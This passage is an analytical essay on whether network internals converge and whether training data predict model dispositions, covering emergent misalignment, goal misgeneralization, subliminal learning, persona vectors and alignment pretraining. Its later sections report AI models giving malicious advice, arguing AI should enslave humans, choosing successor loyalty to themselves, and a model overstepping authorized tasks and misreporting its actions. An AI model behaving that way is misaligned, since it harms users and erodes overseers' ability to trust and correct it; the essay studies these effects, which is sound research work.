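Similar neighbors are only one way for networks to be alike. A network that distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" has to encode who did what, and it could do so in several ways. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks use a scheme called a *tensor product representation*. This treats a sentence as a set of *fillers*, such as "cats", in *roles*, such as subject. In the formula

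representation = W(Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>i</sub>) + *b*

*f*<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers for a filler and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the list for its role. ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The scheme adds the results for all the filler-role pairs, and W and *b* then stretch, rotate and shift the total. In the simplest case, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the sequence CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3).

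McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's internal activity. When they replaced the activity with the formula's output, the network still gave largely the same answers. They tested three classes of network on small list tasks, such as reversing a series of letters, and then seven language models. They studied one of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more extensively, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

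Two further tests make it less likely that the formula merely fitted the data. When the researchers edited the activity for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that were absent from the sentences used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject. If the network had stored each combination separately, there would have been no basis for predicting the new ones.

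This is good evidence that quite different architectures can learn the same general scheme when a task depends on structure, as Shai and colleagues found on a smaller scale when they predicted the geometry of beliefs from the source of the data. But it doesn't show that more capable networks follow the scheme more closely. Two networks can also both fit the formula but have different neighbors and distances in their representations, because W can stretch each representation differently.

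### Identical pictures from different networks

A 2025 study by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gives reason not to infer internal order from good outputs. They examined small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the color at every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

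The networks produced practically the same pictures but differed internally. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network that drew a skull could open or close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues called the trained networks' representations *fractured*, because the networks computed related parts of the picture separately, and *entangled*, because they mixed unrelated parts together. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can perform the same function with different internal representations.

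The study is weaker evidence about highly capable networks. Drawing one picture is an easy task, so the contravariance principle implies it should have many solutions. The two groups also came from very different processes, so the difference between them may be another effect of training history. Researchers could test the principle more directly by making the task harder in steps. They could require the trained network to draw the skull with its mouth open to various degrees, then from various angles, and check whether the disorder decreased.

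### Similarity to brains

Huh and colleagues count the similarity between networks and brains as further evidence of convergence. Brains and vision networks both have to find the structure in images, so they may have arrived at similar solutions. But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that vision networks were becoming worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. The networks that were best at classifying photographs predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons less well than some earlier, less accurate ones. The predictions improved when the researchers also trained networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people find informative.

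This counts against the idea that any system good at recognizing objects must work as the brain does. The visual cortex may be adapted to a task other than classifying photographs for a benchmark. Networks could still be converging with each other even as they grow less like the cortex.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, doubt that the task alone could explain a network's resemblance to brains, because many algorithms could perform the same task. They think a few constraints narrow the choice, especially the need to limit energy use and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative.

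Suppose two neurons have to encode two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, that each vary evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron encodes one quantity, its activity must be raised by at least 1 to avoid going negative, so its average activity is 1. If the neurons instead encode the mixtures (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2, which vary between −1.41 and 1.41, the average has to be 1.41. Mixing takes 41% more activity and conveys no more information, so a system that saves energy should keep the quantities separate. But the distance between any two inputs is the same in both arrangements, so neither CKA nor neighbor overlap could distinguish them.

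The architecture can also change the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell describe research on networks that had to remember sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks, which update their activity at each step, developed a mechanism like one in the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent networks with a separate external memory, on the same kind of task, developed a mechanism more like one in the hippocampal formation. The authors say their thesis is far from established, particularly for vision, where researchers often don't know what task the brain is performing. Still, these examples favor explaining the resemblance to the brain by both the task and the machine's limits, rather than by the task alone.

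### Shared mistakes

Models can also become more alike in their errors, which are part of their behavior rather than their internals. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time on questions with four options, and their errors are random and independent, they give the same answer about 81% of the time. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option only a third of the time. In a 2025 study of language models, Shashwat Goel and colleagues corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

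Simon expected errors to reveal a system's inner limits, but the errors that capable models share don't necessarily show that the models have the same internals. As with failures on puzzles, shared data or a shared architecture could also produce these errors. For example, quite different models may all learn a false claim that appears on many websites. The same doubt applies to the default answers that models share on puzzles with several solutions.

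Errors in the answer key could add to the trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 questions that a weak model and a strong model both answer correctly. If the weak model misses 40 other questions, 5 of its 45 apparent errors (11%) come from the key. If the strong model misses only 5 others, half of its 10 apparent errors do. Two strong models would then appear to share many mistakes on questions they both got right. Researchers can remove this effect by checking the answers to every question that the strongest models miss.

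### Separating the task from shared data and design

It is hard to separate these causes by comparing existing models. The 78 vision models differed in architecture, objective and data, with several of these varying at once. Huh and colleagues themselves warn that researchers' preferences and the available hardware favor similar designs. A decisive test would be to train new networks on samples from the same training distribution that have no examples in common. The table below lists what could explain agreement between two networks for each combination.

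| | Same training examples | Separate training examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | task, examples or architecture | task or architecture |
| **Different architectures** | task or examples | task |

Researchers would compare equally capable networks and repeat the comparison at several levels of capability. Without this matching, a difference in capability could look like an effect of architecture. They would also have to use the same training objective and procedure, and choose the layers, the share of neighbors and the calibration method beforehand.

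If greater capability ties a network's internals to its task, agreement between networks with different architectures and separate training examples should rise with each level of capability. It should also approach the agreement between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which is the most one could reasonably expect. If agreement stayed flat while networks with the same architecture or examples became more alike, the task would not be the cause. Testing the same networks on questions with verified answers could show whether their mistakes follow the same pattern.

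A similarity score does not show whether one network could use another's representation. Researchers could test this with *model stitching*, described by Huh and colleagues, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible at that point. In the first such study, on image networks, early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

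To separate the effect of harder tasks from that of size, the researchers could train networks of one size on an increasing number of tasks, and networks of increasing size on the same tasks. The contravariance principle predicts that the networks' internals will agree more as tasks are added, while the capacity hypothesis predicts that they will agree more as size increases. Testing the full Platonic hypothesis also requires comparing networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. If their internals did not agree, that would not show that a task leaves a network's internals undetermined, because networks with different training distributions have different training tasks.

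## Whether training data and objective suffice to predict a model's dispositions

A developer cannot test a model in every situation it will meet. For the remaining situations the developer has to know the model's dispositions, and would like to infer them from the training data and the objective. People who think this is possible may be making any of three claims:

- *Determination*: the data and objective fix the disposition, so any network trained with them will acquire it.
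- *Simulation*: someone can discover the disposition by training a smaller or similar model on the same data and testing it.
- *Reading*: someone can work out the disposition by studying the data and objective, without training anything.

Even if the training data and objective determine a model's dispositions, we might not be able to predict those dispositions from reading the data and objective. Simon made a similar point about computer simulation. He agreed with critics that a simulation is no better than its assumptions, but argued that we can still learn something new from one, because even correct premises may have consequences that are very hard to find. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations for the local behavior of the atmosphere but need a computer to work out how vast numbers of variables interact. A training program and its data are also premises whose consequences may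 be very hard to find.

Simon added that a simulation becomes easier as we ignore more detail, because it has to reproduce only the structure that affects the property we care about. Researchers rely on this when they train a small model to study a large one. The small model can contain far less knowledge, as long as it responds the same way to whatever in the data produces the disposition being studied.

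### What readers of the data missed

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found the effect across several model families, sizes and training settings.

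Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the user's request, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code can't explain the original result by themselves. One plausible explanation is that the assistant harms an unsuspecting user in the original conversations but is being helpful in the others.

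When Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, they rated the actual results highly surprising, though this explanation is easy to accept once we know those results. Recognizing a listed result as plausible should be easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the survey is good evidence that experts at the time could not have predicted emergent misalignment by reading the data. It is weaker evidence about what readers can predict now that they know what to look for.

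In a simpler case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its skill at the game but used it to pursue something other than the reward.

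A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin mattered little to the trained agent. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

A careful reader of the training setup could have noticed that "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, partly because networks are biased toward simple functions, but it is not always obvious which goal is easier. In one of their mazes, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in the training data favored color over shape. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials).

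Even data that distinguish two goals may not determine which one an agent learns. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere. Someone who knew that the data contained some examples distinguishing the goals would still have had to guess how many were enough.

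Simulation may still work in the cases where reading failed. Langosco and colleagues got the same behavior from several random starting points, so anyone who had trained one such agent and thought to test it with the coin moved could have predicted what the next agent would do.

### How a number sequence can pass on a preference

The main evidence that training data and objective do not determine a model's dispositions comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models with independent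 starting weights, and they gave a mathematical reason why sharing starting weights should matter.

Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, θ<sub>0</sub>. Let *L* be a loss that falls as a model becomes more inclined to name owls, and let *g* be its gradient at θ<sub>0</sub>, which lists how fast *L* rises as each weight increases. One small training step of size *a* changes the teacher's weights by −*a g*.

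The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be a table of how fast each of these outputs changes as each weight increases. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about −*a* J*g*. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size *b*, its weights change by

Δ = −*a b* J<sup>T</sup>J*g*

and the loss for naming owls changes by about

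*g* · Δ = −*a b* |J*g*|²

A square is never negative, so this loss can't rise. It falls unless the teacher's step left all the unrelated outputs unchanged. The argument works even though none of the outputs concerns owls.

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. A network has two weights, and a higher first weight makes it more inclined to name owls. Training has raised the teacher's first weight by 0.1, while the student still has the teacher's original weights. On some number sequence, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Gradient descent closes this gap by raising the student's first weight by 0.02 and its second by 0.04, since 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1. The student therefore becomes more inclined to name owls, as the teacher did. Suppose another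 student starts from weights where raising the first weight lowers the output by 1 per unit. To raise its output by the same 0.1, gradient descent lowers its first weight by 0.02 and raises its second by 0.04, which makes it less inclined to name owls.

The argument covers only one small training step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same squared form for networks with two separate sets of outputs, and acknowledge that many steps of training break its symmetry. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, and its other three outputs had no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It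 still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each of the student's steps with the direction that would have improved its classification of digits. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed in the helpful direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's three outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the alignment caused the transfer in this small network. Language models trained on sampled numbers are a much less controlled case.

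### Whether the student needs the teacher's starting point

The gradient argument shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student must share the structures that turn a preference into a particular pattern of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They fine-tuned small Pythia language models on numbers from teachers that favored an animal, and control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favored the animal more than every control did, and how far the median student in that group exceeded its own control.

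| What the teacher's and student's original models shared | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some preference transferred in every condition, including between models with different architectures, and Tang and colleagues' statistical tests showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. So Cloud and colleagues' requirement is too strict, but a shared starting point makes transfer through numbers much stronger. That advantage may depend on the training method. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, students from the same original model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

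The results with numbers are still evidence against determination, because the table includes pairs of models that had trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Numbers from a given teacher usually had a large effect on a student that shared its starting weights and little effect on one that didn't. A defender of determination can't explain that difference by counting the students' earlier training as part of their data, since that training was the same. The drop from 35.3 points to 6.0 when only the order differed is further evidence for order effects.

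A model's dispositions also depend on the fine-tuning method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added matrix whose *rank* limits how many independent directions of change it can make. In one series of experiments, the model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and in 21% after training at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Subliminal learning disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Even so, the results with LoRA depended on the rank, which neither the data nor the objective specifies.

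The preference was also less stable than one might expect a disposition to be. The model that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers was trained with a system prompt introducing it as Qwen. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 13%.

Subliminal learning also makes it much harder to predict a model's dispositions by reading its training data. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn according to how often the teacher had begun an answer with each number. In Pythia, these sequences retained 40–92% of the transfer, so a statistician could have detected something unusual in the data. But without the model, nobody could tell from a table of number frequencies whether the teacher preferred dogs or elephants. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that traced transfer to a few positions where teachers with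 different preferences would write different tokens, and finding those positions requires running the teachers. Even knowing the teacher's preference may not be enough to predict the student's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Reading the data through the model

Forecasts improve when researchers use the model to interpret the data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*. To find one for sycophancy, they subtracted a model's average internal activity during ordinary answers from its average during sycophantic ones. The result is a direction *v*. For any answer with average activity *h*, the projection

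*h* · *v* / |*v*|

measures how far its activity lies in the sycophantic direction. Before fine-tuning a model, they compared the average projection of the training answers with that of the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large positive difference suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic.

Chen and colleagues found that this difference correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after training. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts) in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The method can therefore rank datasets by risk, but the correlation doesn't establish how often a model will misbehave in a new setting. The forecaster must also choose the trait beforehand. A developer who measured only sycophancy would get no warning that training on insecure code could produce malice.

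*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and still change a model's behavior after later training, which suggests that the same approach could work earlier in training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. Both results support the combined view of task and machine, since these forecasts need the starting model as well as the data.

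Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made more precise forecasts by a different route. They fine-tuned five models of between 7 and 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. If *p* is the rate of bad answers on the training subject and *q* the rate on another, they found that

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

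where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The numbers α and β depend on the two subjects, but much the same line often fitted all five models. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.63, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 36% of the time. At 98%, the figure would be about 60%.

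Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method as a forecast by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. These results are good evidence for simulation, at least among models of similar size. But the forecaster has to train the new model and measure *p* before predicting *q*, and some predictions were much worse than the median. For models trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

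Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the slope from medical advice to home repairs depended on which layers they trained. It was 0.37 when they trained only the last three layers of each model and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. In the example above, if α stayed the same, a model with 98% unsafe medical answers would give unsafe repair advice about 40% of the time at the lower slope, instead of 60%. The data and objective were the same in both cases, which is another reason to doubt that they determine a model's dispositions.

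### Changing what the same answers teach

*Inoculation prompting* uses the idea behind the teaching experiment to prevent unwanted traits. Researchers train a model on insecure code but add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training prompt. When the trained model is later prompted without that instruction, it rarely shows the broad misbehavior. The answers in the training data are unchanged, so a forecast based only on the answers would wrongly predict that misbehavior. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behavior.

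*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also shows that inoculated models can still display the trait. They behaved well with no system prompt and with one describing a helpful, honest assistant, but "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back. Prompts about code also did so to some degree, even "You write secure code". The method therefore changes the conditions under which a disposition appears. It would have been correct to predict that the model would behave well by default, but not that it had learned nothing harmful.

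*Data attribution* instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior. If *B* measures the behavior and ℓ is the loss on one example, a small training step of size *b* on that example changes *B* by about

−*b* ∇*B* · ∇ℓ

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. This is the same kind of product as in the argument about owls. Adding it up over training gives an estimate of the example's total effect. *Influence functions*, a related method, estimate how the finished model would differ if the example had counted slightly more, and also take account of the curvature of the loss.

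Both estimates are most reliable for small changes. They can mislead when researchers remove many examples at once, because the remaining examples would have trained a different model. The best check is to retrain without the examples identified as responsible and see whether the behavior disappears. In the digit experiment, the helpful part of each step was tiny, but together these parts raised accuracy from 10% to 55%, so a method that discarded very small contributions would have missed the cause. Attribution also requires a trained model and a chosen behavior to measure, so it is more useful for explaining a known disposition, or one that appears in a small trial model, than for discovering an unexpected one.

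### Text about AI in the training data

Language models are pretrained on a lot of text about AI, including the kind of stories that may have led Bing to threaten its users. One would naturally predict that such text makes a model behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They removed most text about AI from one model's data and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the data of two others. One of these two models got documents in which AI systems behaved well in dangerous situations, and the other got documents in which they misbehaved.

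The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. For example, the model might have to decide whether to design its successor to be loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The questions came in two sets. The added documents described situations like those in the first set, but the researchers wrote none for the second.

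| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The natural forecast was right about the direction of most of these effects, but their size would have been hard to predict. The good examples lowered the rate by 36 points and the bad ones raised it by only 6, with no effect on the second set. The models were also choosing between two written options, and they may behave differently when they can act. The reported error margins reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again.

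Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made 9% harmful choices, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before the further training, as one would naturally forecast. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. A forecaster therefore has to know how the stages of training interact as well as what data each contains.

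### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking with the user, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous model on two unnamed safety evaluations.

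OpenAI had chosen the training data and objectives, and presumably knew them better than anyone else. It still produced a model that it decided not to release, and it needed tests to establish how the model behaved. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it then planned to investigate what had caused the decline. This is evidence that, in practice, knowing the data and objectives was not a substitute for testing the model.

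This case is not evidence that nobody could have predicted the behavior. OpenAI has not published a forecast that the tests contradicted, and its staff may have thought such a result likely and trained the model anyway. The case is also not evidence against the view that a training recipe determines a model's dispositions, since the same recipe might produce the same disposition every time.

A defender of task-based explanation could even claim this case as support. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a conflict between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authorization. If training rewarded finished tasks and rarely penalized unauthorized steps, we would expect a well-adapted model to overstep. But OpenAI has not disclosed the rewards, and this explanation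 came after the result. It would be much more convincing if someone had used the rewards to predict how often the model would overstep, and in what kinds of task.

### A forecasting test

To test how well training data and objective predict a model's dispositions, researchers could forecast the dispositions of many models before training them, then score the forecasts. They would draw, say, 100 fine-tuning datasets and reward schemes at random from a large pool, so that nobody could pick only surprising cases or only easy ones. The pool should include pairs that differ in one respect, such as insecure code with and without a request for teaching material. It should also include rewards that two different goals would satisfy, and datasets of numbers written by other models.

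Three groups of forecasters would predict how often each trained model will show each behavior on a list. Some test questions should be far from the training subject, and some should not look like a test, since models may behave differently when they recognize one.

| Forecasters receive | What their success would support |
|---|---|
| The data and objective | Reading |
| The data, the objective and access to the starting model | Reading with the help of the inner environment |
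| All of these, and small models trained on the same data | Simulation |

The researchers would then train each target model several times, varying the starting weights, the architecture and the layers or rank used in fine-tuning. If the models differed by more than the measurement error, determination would be false for that behavior. Their spread would also limit the other claims. For example, if the rate of unsafe answers varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even the best possible forecast from the data and objective would have an average squared error of 25 squared percentage points.

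Forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that training will leave each behavior unchanged. Their score could be

1 − (average squared error of the forecasts) / (average squared error of the simple rule)

If the simple rule had an error of 400, readers 300 and forecasters with small models 100, readers would score 25% and the forecasters 75%. The highest score anyone could expect from the data and objective is about 94%.

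Showing forecasters a list of behaviors would reveal part of the answer, as it would have for emergent misalignment. So before seeing the list, each forecaster should write down any unexpected behavior that the training might produce. A separate team that had not seen the forecasts would search the trained models for such behavior, and the researchers would count how much of it at least one forecaster had predicted. They would also count the predicted problems that never appeared, so that a forecaster could not do well by predicting every imaginable fault.

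Researchers would need to repeat the test with larger target models while keeping the trial models small, because developers most need forecasts for models that are too expensive to train twice. Testing forecasts about pretraining this way would cost much more. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, and those models were far smaller than a leading commercial one. A developer could reduce the cost by recording forecasts for models it already plans to train. It could then publish the forecasts with the test results, including those for models it decides not to release.
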